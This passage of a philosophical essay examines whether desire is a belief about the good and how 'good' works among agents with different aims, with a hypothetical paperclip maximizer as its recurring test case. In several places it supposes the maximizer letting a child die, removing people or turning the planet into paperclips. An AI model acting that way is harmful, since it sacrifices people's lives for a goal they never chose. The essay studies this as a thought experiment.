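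Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a complete description of an outcome includes what is good in it. In his example, pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. He says this outcome would be good, because pain is good in it, and that his actual opinion of pain affects only how likely he thinks the outcome is. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a description as complete as Lewis needs would have to include a claim about the outcome's own goodness. People can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that such claims exist.

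Whether Invariance is true depends on what "desire" means. If it means how welcome some news would be, Invariance is false. But the collector can be as glad to own her first stamp as she once was eager to get it. If her gladness counts as the same desire, Invariance is plausible and Lewis's argument still has some force.

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, proved a stronger version of Lewis's result but also described three ways of escaping it. Lewis's opponent can say that it applies only to impossibly idealised agents, or that decision theory lacks the means to express the opponent's view. The third escape is to replace Jeffrey's averaging rule with a causal one, which scores an act by what it would bring about and not by what it would be evidence for. Suppose a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she foresaw that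 you would take only that box, and nothing if she didn't. You may also take an open box that holds a smaller sum. Taking only the closed box would be good evidence that it holds the million, but your choice can't change what is in either box, and taking both gets you more whatever the closed box holds, so the causal rule favours taking both.

Learning *A* can change *A*'s score under the causal rule, which blocks the third step of Lewis's argument. Lewis used causal scores to say what people should choose and Jeffrey's rule to say what they desire. Byrne and Hájek object to treating choice and desire so differently. But Williams points out that the two rules agree for someone who is certain how everything causally depends on everything else, and concludes that the causal rule offers no easy way around Lewis's argument.

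Campbell accepts Invariance but thinks the argument is unsound for another reason. He lets *H* be the claim that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true, he says, that it would be good if a good state of affairs obtained, so a rational person has a credence of 1 that *H* is good. From this and Desire-as-Belief, he derives:

$$C(A \text{ is good}) = C(H \mid A)$$

So the credence that *A* is good is always implicitly conditional on *A*. Updating on *A* can't change it, and Lewis was wrong to treat "*A* is good" as a claim that could be true or false independently of *A*. If Campbell is right, the four cases in the table misrepresent the collector's beliefs.

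But Lewis had argued in 1976 that there is no claim in which a person's credence always equals a conditional credence. Campbell acknowledges that this would give Lewis an argument against the thesis, but replies that it would be a different argument and that the 1976 result is controversial. Even so, Campbell's derivation seems to help Lewis. The table looks like an ordinary set of beliefs, and if Desire-as-Belief implies that no rational person could have them, that counts against the thesis.

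### If the meaning of "good" depends on the agent's state of mind

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, accept Lewis's proof but avoid its conclusion by questioning his assumption that "It would be good for the museum to buy the collection" makes the same claim before and after the news. An indexical word can pick out different things on different occasions, as "now" picks out the time at which it is said. If "good" is indexical and what it picks out depends on the speaker's current credences and desires, the collector's sentence may make a different claim after she hears from her friend.

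Lewis refuted the thesis that there is a single claim in which a rational person's credence always equals her desire for *A*, whatever her state of mind. Hájek and Pettit suggest that each state of mind has a claim for which this equality holds, but that the claim can differ from one state to another. The meaning of "good" must then change as a person learns, not just from person to person, because only one person's beliefs change in the example.

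Her desire stays at 0.6, so after the news the sentence must express a claim to which she gives a credence of 0.6. It might remain true throughout the first case, which now has a credence of 0.375, and become false in two fifths of the third case. The third case would then contribute 0.225, bringing the total to 0.6. Her credence in the new claim given a purchase would also be 0.6, so the contradiction would disappear.

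Lewis foresaw this reply and wrote that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". If the claim can be different for each state of mind, we only have to find something that the person happens to believe to the right degree. Perhaps the collector has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain in Lyon on Friday. We could stipulate that "It would be good for the museum to buy the collection" means that it will rain in Lyon on Friday, and choose another claim when her credences change. Her desire would always equal a belief, but we would have no reason to call it a belief about what is good.

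Hájek and Pettit answer that a victory still counts if it is easy. They also accuse Lewis of changing the question, because in 1988 he set out to refute one kind of necessary connection between beliefs and desires, but by 1996 he was asking for a belief about what is *objectively* good. They add that the task may not be so easy, since someone with only a limited number of different credences may have a desire whose strength equals none of them. Their most important answer to the rain example is that some well-known ethical theories give a principled reason for the meaning of evaluative words to change with the agent's state of mind.

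One such theory is subjectivism, on which someone who calls a thing good is saying that she approves of it. What would make her sentence true changes with her attitudes. This gives "good" a suitable connection with desire, but her credence that a thing is good may not match the strength of her desire for it. The collector might be certain that she approves of the purchase but approve of it only mildly, so her credence would be close to 1 and her desire weak. Bradley and Stefánsson make the related point that Hájek and Pettit's version has no degrees of goodness and so can't deal with Ann and Bob.

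Critics also often complain that subjectivism makes disagreement impossible, since a person who approves of something and another who disapproves can both be telling the truth about themselves. Hájek and Pettit reply that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in attitude is a sign that at least one of them has formed an attitude badly, which gives them something to discuss. This may be true of two stamp collectors, but it helps little with a person and a paperclip maximizer, who have no reason to assume that their minds work alike.

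A desire may be better understood as a belief about what is right than as a belief about what is good. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think the right act is the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own credences. A new test result can then change which treatment is right for a doctor to give, even though the patient's illness hasn't changed. Hájek and Pettit argue that other moral theories must also take account of credences. Someone who thinks he must keep his promises whatever the consequences still has to rely on what he remembers promising, and on how likely an act is to keep the promise. On all these theories, which acts are right for an agent depends on what the agent believes, so Lewis's proof does not apply.

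They compare this with "rational" in the sense of having the highest expected utility by one's own credences. Few people would find it strange that what is rational in this sense changes when someone's beliefs do. But the comparison reveals a difficulty, because a belief about which option has the highest expected utility doesn't have the same degrees as a desire, unless the agent is unsure of its own calculations. The maximizer expected 90 paperclips from policy A and 100 from policy B. It can work out that B is the rational choice, so its credence is 1 that B is rational and 0 that A is. Yet it scores A almost as highly as B.

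Bradley and Stefánsson reach a similar view about indexicality by a different argument. They show that Broome's thesis follows from Jeffrey's rule once we sort worlds by how good they are. But news loses its value as it becomes certain, so learning must move worlds from one degree of goodness to another. They stress that the order of the worlds can stay the same. Similarly, a climber who measures the height of every peak from where she stands will get new figures as she climbs, but the highest peak will still be the highest. Someone who thinks goodness is objective can accept this kind of change.

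Hájek and Pettit allow that their proposal may be compatible with the spirit of Hume's view. They say that when Hume separated belief from desire, he surely had in mind beliefs about a world that doesn't depend on our desires, and they take Lewis's result to support separating desire from beliefs of that kind.

### The maximizer's desires

Desire-as-Belief can't account even for Ann and Bob, so opponents of the maximizer can't use it to show that the maximizer is irrational. If the thesis were true, a rational agent that wanted paperclips would have to believe, to the same degree, that paperclips were good, and an agent that wanted them without believing this would be irrational. But that agent could still have a goal, and Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a Humean could accept the thesis as a requirement of rationality.

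The guise of the good doesn't require desire and belief to match this exactly. Raz requires only that people who act intentionally believe there is *some* good in what they do, and this belief could accompany every such action without determining how strongly anyone wants to act. Lewis's argument applies even less to Tenenbaum, who takes desires to be appearances rather than beliefs.

The maximizer satisfies Broome's thesis, but that alone doesn't show that it judges paperclips good. If we let the world's degree of goodness be the number of paperclips in it, policy B has an expected goodness of 100, which is how strongly the machine desires it. But the formula works whatever we take the degrees to measure, and Bradley and Stefánsson note that they could measure how far an agent's desires are satisfied. To show that the maximizer judges paperclips good, one must therefore explain why its scores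 are opinions about goodness and not just the order in which it pursues things.

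## Whether a goal without approval gives its holder a reason

If the maximizer's scores are only the order in which it pursues things, it may still have a goal, but perhaps the goal gives it no reason to act. The philosopher Warren Quinn raised a similar doubt about people, using the example of a man who turns on every silent radio within reach. The man isn't trying to hear music, news or anything else.

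By Smith's account of desire, this man seems to want the radios on, since he does whatever he believes will turn them on. Yet it is hard to believe that he has any reason to turn the next knob, or that walking past it would be a mistake. Gewirth and Korsgaard argued that acting for a purpose commits an agent to valuing it, but Quinn's man seems to have a purpose without valuing it, and acting on it seems pointless even for him.

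### Why it is rational to act on a desire

Gregory (2018), in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, examines the argument that Quinn and others based on this thought, and calls it probably the most important argument for the guise of the good. It begins like this:

1. A bare disposition to do something does not make it rational to do it.
2. A desire to do something does help to make it rational.
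3. So a desire is more than a bare disposition.

"Rational" here means sensible from the agent's own perspective. Betting regularly on horses may look foolish until the gambler explains that she wants to find out how bookmakers treat regular customers. Gregory also imagines Evita, who prefers adventure to beer and beer to caffeine. She can climb the Alps, tour a brewery or go to a café. If she wants nothing else, it is rational for her to climb. Smith's theory implies, correctly, that she is disposed to climb. But she is also disposed to squint in bright light and to trip when distracted, and there is nothing rational about doing either. Gregory concludes that the theory is incomplete, though not necessarily false, because it doesn't explain what is special about the dispositions that make up her desires.

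The guise of the good offers the explanation that Evita sees adventure in a favourable light. Tenenbaum would say that adventure appears good to her, but Gregory thinks desires can't be appearances. People can reason their way to a desire, as when someone looks into a trip to Tonga and ends up wanting to go, but reasoning doesn't change the colour a wall appears to have. Desires can also be irrational. Someone deciding whether to attend a conference might prefer going by train to flying, flying to staying at home, and staying at home to going by train. If three lines looked longer than one another in the same circular way, the viewer would have a strange illusion but would not be irrational.

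Gregory's most important objection is that appearances support beliefs, not actions. Suppose you have to bet on which Müller-Lyer line is longer, knowing that they are equal. How they look should make no difference to your bet. Likewise, if a drink looks good to a man who is sure it would do him no good, its looking good doesn't make drinking it any more rational. Tenenbaum could reply that the appearance still makes the drinking intelligible. That might be enough to answer Anscombe's question "Why?", but Quinn's argument is about what it is rational to do.

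In Gregory's own view, to desire to do something is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. He adds that an action is rational to the extent that the agent believes she has reason to do it. Together these claims explain why it is rational to act on desires, and why touring the brewery would be less rational for Evita than climbing but more rational than going to the café.

This view resembles the one Lewis attacked, but it is about reasons, and Gregory suggests that the strength of a desire depends on how strong the agent believes the reason to be. The case of Ann and Bob is therefore no problem for this view, because you can believe that your reason to save both is twice as strong as your reason to save Ann alone.

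On Gregory's view, if the radio man doesn't believe he has any reason to turn on radios, he doesn't desire to. The same goes for the maximizer and its paperclips. But Gregory's main claim is only that *if* desires present their objects favourably, they do so as beliefs. He points out that someone who finds it incredible that desires are beliefs could use his argument against the guise of the good.

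### Desires that survive a change of mind

Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, finds Gregory's view not credible for "basic desires", which come over people without any decision, such as a desire for something sweet. Tom wants a slice of a rather dry sponge cake because of its chocolate coating. A scientist then alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and give him no pleasure. Tom believes the scientist and now thinks the coating counts against eating the cake, but he still feels drawn to it. If his desire were a belief that he had reason to eat the cake, a rational person in his position would have dropped the desire.

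Gregory has said that a heroin addict in a similar position has a primitive compulsion, not a desire. Shaw suspects special pleading, and Tom's attraction to cake does look like an ordinary desire. However, it isn't clear that this desire still makes eating the cake even slightly rational. Shaw can say that it would if Tom's knowledge of the pain didn't defeat it, but Gregory can answer that the desire lost its rational force exactly when Tom lost the belief.

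Shaw's other example is harder for Gregory. Uma is a young child who wants an ice cream and has no concept of a justifying reason. Her desire seems to make choosing the ice cream as sensible for her as it would be for an adult.

Shaw explains this through biology. The mechanisms that produce our desires exist because they led our ancestors to eat, drink, flee and mate. Shaw assumes that people have reasons to do such things, at least for their own sake, and concludes that the function of these mechanisms is to make us respond to some of the reasons we have. A desire is an exercise of this ability to respond to reasons, much as a good shot is an exercise of an archer's skill. For example, a shopper who notices some red strawberries finds that her attention keeps returning to their colour or remembered taste, and she feels inclined to give these features weight when deciding what to do. She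 treats the redness as a reason without having to think that it is one.

On this account, it matters where the radio man's disposition came from and whether anything about a silent radio seems to him to favour turning it on. People can learn to want money or a trip to Mars, so an odd goal may still be connected to the biological ones. The maximizer has no ancestors, and it would not be enough to extend the account by saying that its function is to make paperclips because its designers built it for that. Shaw's mechanisms put people in touch with reasons only because people already have reasons to eat and drink, and nobody has shown that the machine has a reason to make paperclips.

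### Humean replies

A Humean can deny that the radio man has a real desire. Perhaps wanting something means being disposed to pursue it *because* the thought of getting it is pleasant and the thought of missing it is not. If the idea of a house full of playing radios delighted the man, he would have an eccentric hobby, and turning on another radio would make some sense. Without any such pleasure, he has only an urge. The Humean might add that someone with a real desire keeps noticing chances to satisfy it and makes plans.

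This reply seems to depend mostly on pleasure. If the man lay awake planning a route past every radio shop in town but took no pleasure in the prospect, his behaviour would be even more puzzling. The reply is also a problem for any Humean who wants to use the maximizer as an example. The machine plans better than anyone, but nobody has said that it enjoys the thought of paperclips, so if desire requires pleasure, the maximizer doesn't desire them.

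Another Humean reply is that rationality requires only consistency between means and ends. If the man has the goal of turning radios on, believes that turning the knob would do it, and has no competing goal, he would fail by his own standard if he walked past. Squinting is different, because a woman who keeps her eyes open in bright light has not failed at anything she was trying to do. This is a reasonable answer to the question about dispositions, but like Beyleveld's principle, it leaves the man free to give up the goal instead. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, written thirty years after *The Moral Problem*, Smith still asks whether reason can criticise such desires. He rejects his earlier answer and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

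Some philosophers hold that desires are the source of normative reasons. McCormack (2022), in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, illustrates the appeal of this view with the example of Ruth, who stretches her aching legs on a long flight. If someone asks why, "I just wanted to" seems a complete justification. But the simplest version of the theory also implies that if Ruth had a baffling desire to drink a can of paint, she would have a reason to drink it.

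Mark Schroeder accepts this result. He thinks we say "no reason" when we mean a tiny reason that other reasons heavily outweigh. For example, he says we all have a reason to eat our cars, because they contain iron and we need iron. McCormack replies that when Ruth considers what to do, her desire for the paint won't strike her as even a small reason.

Schroeder's explanation works less well for the maximizer. Ruth's desire to stay healthy can outweigh her desire for paint. The maximizer has no other final goal, so if its desire gives it a reason to turn the planet into paperclips, no other desire gives it a reason not to. Anyone who still feels that it has no reason to do this must be thinking of something other than what it wants.

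More cautious versions count only the desires people would have under better conditions, such as knowing all the facts and having reflected on them. Ruth would probably lose her desire for paint. But McCormack points out that we can change the story so that she values swallowing things that aren't food more than she values her health. Her desire might then survive any amount of information and reflection.

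### Agony on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man whose preferences seem irrational although he has his facts right. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesdays are only a convention of the calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

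Parfit concludes that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational." He compares the man with someone who cares equally about every day of the next twelve months and half as much about any day after that. This person would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Parfit also compares him with a man who gives generously to disaster victims living less than a mile from his home but does little for those a quarter of a mile further away.

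Parfit objects to wanting something that is in no respect worth wanting, not to strange desires as such. He thinks wanting parsley on the moon just because one likes the idea is an excellent whim, and he denies that loving or hating cold showers can be irrational. A desire for something in no respect worth wanting gives no reason directly, but it can give one indirectly. A claustrophobic who knows she is safe still has a reason to leave a small room, because she intensely dislikes being in it. If a silent radio tormented Quinn's man, he would have the same kind of reason to turn it on.

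Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in 2009 as one of several "ideally coherent eccentrics", agents whose strange aims survive full information and reflection. Another is Allan Gibbard's imaginary Caligula, who wants only to make other people suffer. Street is a constructivist, which here means she thinks an agent's reasons depend on what follows from that agent's own values. On her view, if Caligula really is coherent, he has most reason to cause suffering, and the Tuesday man has most reason to book the worse operation. The rest of us could still have excellent reasons to stop Caligula.

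Street also thinks that the Tuesday man seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, describes the two ways she imagines him. If the man starts to care at midnight, as in Parfit's story, he works against himself, because on other days he arranges agony for Tuesday and on Tuesday he tries to cancel it. If he doesn't care even on Tuesday, he may be like a monk who calmly detaches himself from the pain of hot coals, so he doesn't really suffer. Street calls this second man Indy.

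Chappell replies that Indy may be avoiding suffering like everyone else, since pain on Tuesdays doesn't make him suffer. To test this, he offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Tuesday, a machine will first make him believe it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said.

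This is a clever test, but it brings back some of the conflict it was meant to remove. While the machine is running, Indy believes it is Wednesday and desperately wants the pain to stop. Chappell can reply that Indy wants this only because he is mistaken about the date. But our horror at the choice may come partly from sympathy with Indy in the machine, and not only from seeing that the preference behind it is irrational.

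### Whether desires can explain the reason to avoid pain

In his later book *On What Matters*, Parfit turned the point into an argument against all theories that base reasons on desires. He argued that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, but someone might have no present desire, even after reflection, that avoiding it would serve, so these theories are false. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, raises the same problem with the more familiar example of a young person who is enjoying feeling free and doesn't care that a fall could put them in a wheelchair for life.

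Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, agrees that we have reasons to avoid agony but thinks a desire-based theory can account for them. Parfit holds that a sensation is bad to have only if the person dislikes it. Sobel argues that this dislike may well be a kind of desire, and an unusually well-informed one, since the person is feeling what she dislikes. He also thinks Parfit defines his opponents' view too narrowly. If a desire-based theory can count the dislike that the man *will* feel on Tuesday, it can imply that he has a reason to choose Wednesday.

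That would give the Tuesday man a reason against his own plans, but only if he minds the pain when it comes. The paperclip maximizer will never mind having made paperclips, and although its victims will mind a great deal, their dislikes are not its own.

One could also argue that the Tuesday man is incoherent because his preferences draw an arbitrary line between one day and the next. Chappell, in *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010), associates this idea with Smith and reports Parfit's reply that a line is arbitrary only when "what we prefer is in no way preferable". If Parfit is right, we can't recognise the incoherence without already having a view about what gives people reasons. Even if he is wrong, the charge would not apply to the maximizer, which counts Tuesday's paperclips and Wednesday's equally. Only Parfit's more basic complaint, that the thing wanted is not worth wanting, applies to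 both.

Parfit's side then has to explain how we know that we, and not the eccentrics, are right about what is worth wanting. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell says that a realist, who takes such truths to be independent of our attitudes, can give a substantive explanation of why our judgement is reliable. Such an explanation presumably relies on some of our own views, for example that pain is bad and that evolution made us averse to it. Street demands an explanation that doesn't assume any of these views. Her demand is reasonable, but it may be impossible to meet, since we also rely on our senses when we explain why our senses are reliable.

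### A goal without a reason

On Parfit's 1984 view, if paperclips are in no respect worth wanting for their own sake, the maximizer's desire gives it no direct reason to make them. It has no indirect reason either, because a shortage of paperclips doesn't distress it. Parfit left open whether everyone is rationally required to care about the needs of others. If everyone is, the maximizer has a reason to spare people even though it doesn't care about them.

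It is less obvious what Street's side should say. *On the limits of idealized values* defines a family of views on which something is valuable relative to an agent if the agent would have certain attitudes to it under ideal conditions. In some versions these attitudes are desires or plans, and in others they are judgements or endorsements. If plans are enough, paperclips are valuable relative to the maximizer, and it has reason to make more of them. If the attitude has to be a judgement, nothing is valuable relative to the maximizer. So a theory that bases reasons on the agent's own outlook may still imply that the maximizer has no reasons, because it lacks the relevant kind of outlook rather than because its outlook is wrong.

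If the machine has no beliefs about reasons, it has no desires in Gregory's sense, and his principle can't explain why it would be rational for it to choose policy B over policy A. But he also describes rationality as what decision theory tries to analyse, and the machine follows that theory perfectly. He could say that it only behaves as a rational agent would. A Humean would say that it is rational about means, and that its lack of a reason for its end is a separate matter.

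None of these verdicts need change what the machine does. "You have no reason to make paperclips" is a normative claim, so, like "Paperclips are bad", it would not change the choice of policy B. The machine has not miscalculated, and it is not acting against its own view of what it has reason to do, because it has no such view. Parfit's criticism could still be true, since a criticism doesn't have to motivate the agent it is about. But we should not expect an agent to pursue a goal less competently because it has no reason for that goal.

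If an argument convinced the stamp collector that she had no reason to complete the set, she would have to either stop or go on doing something she thought pointless. She could end up like Dave in front of the car, unable to make sense of what she was doing. The maximizer, by contrast, could accept every descriptive claim in the same argument and keep pursuing its goal.

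## What "good" means among agents who want different things

Whether the maximizer could also accept or deny that something is good depends on what "good" means, and philosophers have very different accounts of that.

Suppose a child has fallen into a machine at a paperclip factory. Stopping the machine would save her life but mean making 1,000 fewer paperclips. A bystander says, "Saving the child is good." The maximizer leaves the machine running. Suppose for now that it can talk, that it uses "good" for outcomes it pursues and "bad" for outcomes it avoids, and that it replies, "Saving the child is bad."

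### Six accounts of the bystander's sentence

Moral realists think the bystander is saying that the rescue has a property, which it has or lacks regardless of what anyone believes or wants. Moore thought this property was simple and that nobody could define it in other terms. In 1988, Richard Boyd identified goodness with a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship and health. If the maximizer is talking about the same property as the bystander, they contradict each other, and if the bystander is right, the maximizer is mistaken.

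Stephen Finlay argues in *Confusion of Tongues* (2014) that things are good only relative to some end, and that to call something good is to say, roughly, that it makes that end more likely. People often leave the end out because it is obvious, as in "It's good that you brought an umbrella." The bystander's unstated end might be that people live and flourish, while the maximizer's is that there are more paperclips. Both then speak truly, and neither has denied what the other said. Finlay thinks they seem to disagree because speakers who leave out the end talk as if everybody shared it, which puts pressure on a listener who doesn't.

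James Dreier argues in *Internalism and Speaker Relativism* (1990) that moral words resemble "I", which refers to a different person depending on who is speaking. The bystander means that the rescue ranks highly by her own moral system, which consists of her motivating attitudes. (The indexical "good" that Hájek and Pettit proposed also varies with the agent's state of mind.) Finlay's account allows her to call a poison good relative to an end she detests, but on Dreier's the standard for a moral judgement is always the speaker's own. Both speakers can again be right, so the bystander would be mistaken to tell the maximizer that its reply was false. The same would be true of a person arguing with someone whose moral system was very different from hers.

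Yudkowsky ties the word to human values in general. On his account, the bystander is saying that the rescue has features that people value, or would value if they knew more and thought longer. The word refers to the same features even if our values change. If a drug gave everyone a taste for cruelty, people might start calling cruelty good, but it would still be bad in the present sense of the word. The maximizer uses "bad" to mean something else, such as "leading to fewer paperclips", so it isn't contradicting anyone. If it used our words in our sense, it could admit that saving the child is good and still leave the machine running.

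Expressivists deny that the bystander is mainly reporting a fact. Charles Stevenson suggested in 1937 that someone who calls a thing good expresses a liking for it and urges her listener to like it too. He distinguished disagreement in belief from what he later called disagreement in attitude. Two friends may agree about every fact, but if one wants to go to the cinema and the other wants to hear a symphony, they can't spend the evening together unless one gives way. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard replaced likings with plans. People can plan even for situations they will never be in, so the bystander can plan to stop the machine if she is ever in the maximizer's position, which is the opposite of the plan the maximizer is carrying out.

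Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, explains why such a conflict doesn't disappear when we notice that the two have different points of view. Two people facing each other across a table can give different answers about whether the salt is to the right of the pepper, and both can be correct, because left and right depend on where they are sitting. But if they have incompatible plans for what anyone is to do in a certain situation, the difference between their points of view is itself the conflict.

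An expressivist can let the bystander call her own sentence true, since doing so expresses the same attitude again. But she can't also call the maximizer's reply true, because that would express the maximizer's attitude. Expressivists have a harder time explaining longer sentences that contain "good". Someone who says "If saving the child is good, so is saving her brother" has not expressed approval of saving the child, yet "good" seems to mean the same as it did in the bystander's sentence. This problem goes back to Geach, and Timothy Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, thinks expressivists are intellectually credible only if they have a worked-out answer to it.

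J. L. Mackie agreed with realists about what the bystander means, but argued in *Ethics* (1977) that nothing has the property she is talking about. Anyone who recognised such a property would be required to act, whatever they wanted, and Mackie thought this made it too unlike anything else in the world to believe in. On this view, called error theory, the bystander and the maximizer really do disagree, but both are wrong, because each assumes that something has this kind of property.

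Williamson raises a logical difficulty for Jonas Olson's recent version of error theory. If "Torturing for fun is always impermissible" is false, then torturing for fun is sometimes permissible. But that is also a moral claim, and error theorists hold that no moral claim is true. Other error theorists could reply that "permissible" here means only that no moral rule applies, but Olson can't easily say this, because he counts claims about permissibility as moral claims too.

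| Account | What "Saving the child is good" means | Could the maximizer truly reply that it is bad? | Do the two disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism with one shared property | The rescue has a property that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes | Not if the bystander is right | Yes, about a fact |
| Finlay | The rescue makes an unstated end more likely | Yes, relative to its own end | Only in what they want |
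| Dreier | The rescue ranks highly by the speaker's own moral system | Yes, if it has a moral system | Only in attitude |
| Yudkowsky | The rescue has features that human values favour | Yes in its own sense of "bad", but not in ours | No, though their goals conflict |
| Stevenson and Gibbard | The speaker expresses approval or a plan | The bystander can't consistently say so | Yes, in attitude or plan |
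| Mackie | The rescue has a property that demands action | No, because nothing has such a property | Yes, but both are wrong |

### The missionary and the cannibals

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book. By coincidence, the islanders' word for "good" is also "good", and like the English word it is their most general term for commending things. When the missionary uses it, the islanders know that he is commending someone, but they are surprised that he commends meek people, even those with hardly any scalps. The islanders admire bold people who have taken a great many.

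Hare concluded that the missionary's word "good" and the islanders' word share a meaning because people use both to commend, even though they commend different things. He reasoned that if each word merely described the people its speakers apply it to, the missionary's might mean "gentle" and the islanders' might mean "rich in scalps". The missionary could then agree that the best headhunter was "good" in the islanders' sense, and they would have nothing left to argue about, though they obviously do.

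Hare builds part of his conclusion into the story by telling us that the grammar book is right, though most readers share his intuition that we should translate "good" by looking at what people do with the word. A follower of Finlay can also accept the translation, since "makes the relevant end more likely" could be the meaning both on the island and in England. He would deny only that the missionary and the islanders contradict each other, and would say their quarrel is about which end to adopt.

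### Moral Twin Earth

In 1991, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a similar story against Boyd's realism. They adapted Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers is a substance called XYZ instead of H2O. The inhabitants call it "water". The usual view is that "water" refers to H2O when we say it and to XYZ when they say it, because the word refers to the stuff its speakers have been dealing with. Boyd thought "good" refers in much the same way to whatever property regulates our use of it.

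The people of Moral Twin Earth use "good" as we do, to guide their deliberation. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a scenario in which people on Earth tend to call an option good if it maximizes overall happiness, and resent anyone who chooses an option that doesn't. Twin Earthlings call an option good if they can will it as a universal law, and resent anyone who chooses an option they can't. So if killing one person would save five, an Earthling may call the killing good while her twin says it isn't.

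If Boyd's theory is right, an Earthling and her moral twin use "good" for different properties and don't disagree. Yet they seem to be giving different answers to the same question. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) contrasts this with the original Twin Earth story, in which an Earthling says that water is H2O, her twin says that it isn't, and they don't seem to disagree. This suggests that "good" doesn't get its meaning the way "water" does.

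Some realists accept the unwelcome result that the speakers do not disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) reports that several critics tell realists to say this despite our intuitions. Others attack the intuition that the speakers disagree. According to Daniel Muñoz, Janice Dowell thinks it has "no probative value" because speakers have evidence about what the words of their own language mean, but none of us speaks the language of Moral Twin Earth. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the intuition against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to debunk it.

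Dowell is right that we should not put much weight on verdicts about an imaginary language. But real translators have to form views about foreign moral words before they are fluent, and they do so partly from how people use the words to praise and blame. Horgan and Timmons give us that kind of evidence.

The Twin Earth story is weaker evidence that the bystander and the maximizer disagree. Twin Earthlings deliberate, feel resentment and criticise one another, and they differ from us mainly in which acts they approve of. The maximizer might remove people who make too few paperclips, but it doesn't resent them.

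### The Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky's story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) prompts the opposite intuition. The Pebblesorters are a species who care only about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, though they can't say what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps had 23 or 29 pebbles. Then a leader called Biko built a heap of 91 and proclaimed it correct, and the Pebblesorters took centuries to realise that it wasn't. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, and even his own reluctant countrymen gave up building heaps of 1,957.

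The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, though this is never stated in the story. Biko's heap was incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13, and 1,957 is also incorrect because it is 19 × 103. So the Pebblesorters' disputes have right answers, although the Heap Relativists among them say that opinions about pebbles merely follow fashion.

Few readers feel that they disagree with the Pebblesorters. We can agree that a heap of 91 is incorrect in their sense without wanting to scatter it. This fits Yudkowsky's account, in which their word "correct" refers to a property of numbers and our word "good" refers to something humans care about.

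But the Pebblesorters also hold that sorting pebbles is the only justified reason to eat or to mate. Their word guides everything they do, and they use it to condemn one another, so by Hare's test it seems to mean "good" or "right". Someone who agrees with Hare could say that we do disagree with the Pebblesorters, for instance about whether a hungry person with no pebbles to sort has any reason to eat.

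The story may hide this disagreement by making the heaps harmless and by using the word "correct", which sounds technical. If the Pebblesorters killed a child to make room for a heap of 101 and called it right, more readers would want to tell them they were wrong. It would then be harder to believe that we and they were only using a word differently. The reaction still wouldn't show that both species were talking about one property, since an expressivist can explain it just as well.

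### An agent with no word for "good"

The maximizer doesn't need words like "good" and "bad", because it can choose between policies by answering factual questions about paperclips. Suppose it doesn't reply to the bystander and just leaves the machine running.

Perhaps an agent's conduct is enough to give it the concept of good. Williamson describes a leopard chasing an impala. The leopard favours the outcome in which it catches the impala, and the impala is against it. He thinks we can say, without too much of a stretch, that the leopard judges this outcome good and the impala judges it bad. Neither animal needs words for this, just as an animal can know where its prey is without being able to say so. Williamson thinks both judgements are correct and don't conflict, because they are about different properties. He calls such properties "parochial", meaning of merely local interest.

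The example works because animals have needs. Williamson suggests that the relevant properties concern each animal's well-being, and a meal really is good for a leopard. But paperclips don't benefit the maximizer. The property that guides it is leading to more paperclips, and we can name that property without using the word "good".

People use "good" not only to guide their own actions but also to advise strangers and to ask whether something they have always pursued is worth pursuing. The maximizer can't use "leads to more paperclips" to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, because it is trivially true that the policy that leads to more paperclips leads to more paperclips. To act on a goal, an agent needs some way of telling which actions serve it, but it doesn't need a word or concept for questioning that goal.

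The maximizer could still learn our word "good" to predict or persuade us. Hare described an "inverted commas" use of the word, in which speakers refer to what other people call good without commending it themselves. A maximizer that told the bystander "Saving the child is good" in this sense would be describing human opinion.

If the maximizer says nothing, a realist can't accuse it of making a false statement about the child. But it and the bystander can still have what Stevenson called a disagreement in attitude, which requires only that their attitudes be opposed and that at least one of them have a motive for changing or challenging the other's. The bystander has that motive, and would gladly reprogram the maximizer. By the same test, though, a farmer disagrees with the locusts in his wheat, which is hard to believe. Stevenson's account fits best where each side could answer the other.

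### Whose "good" is right

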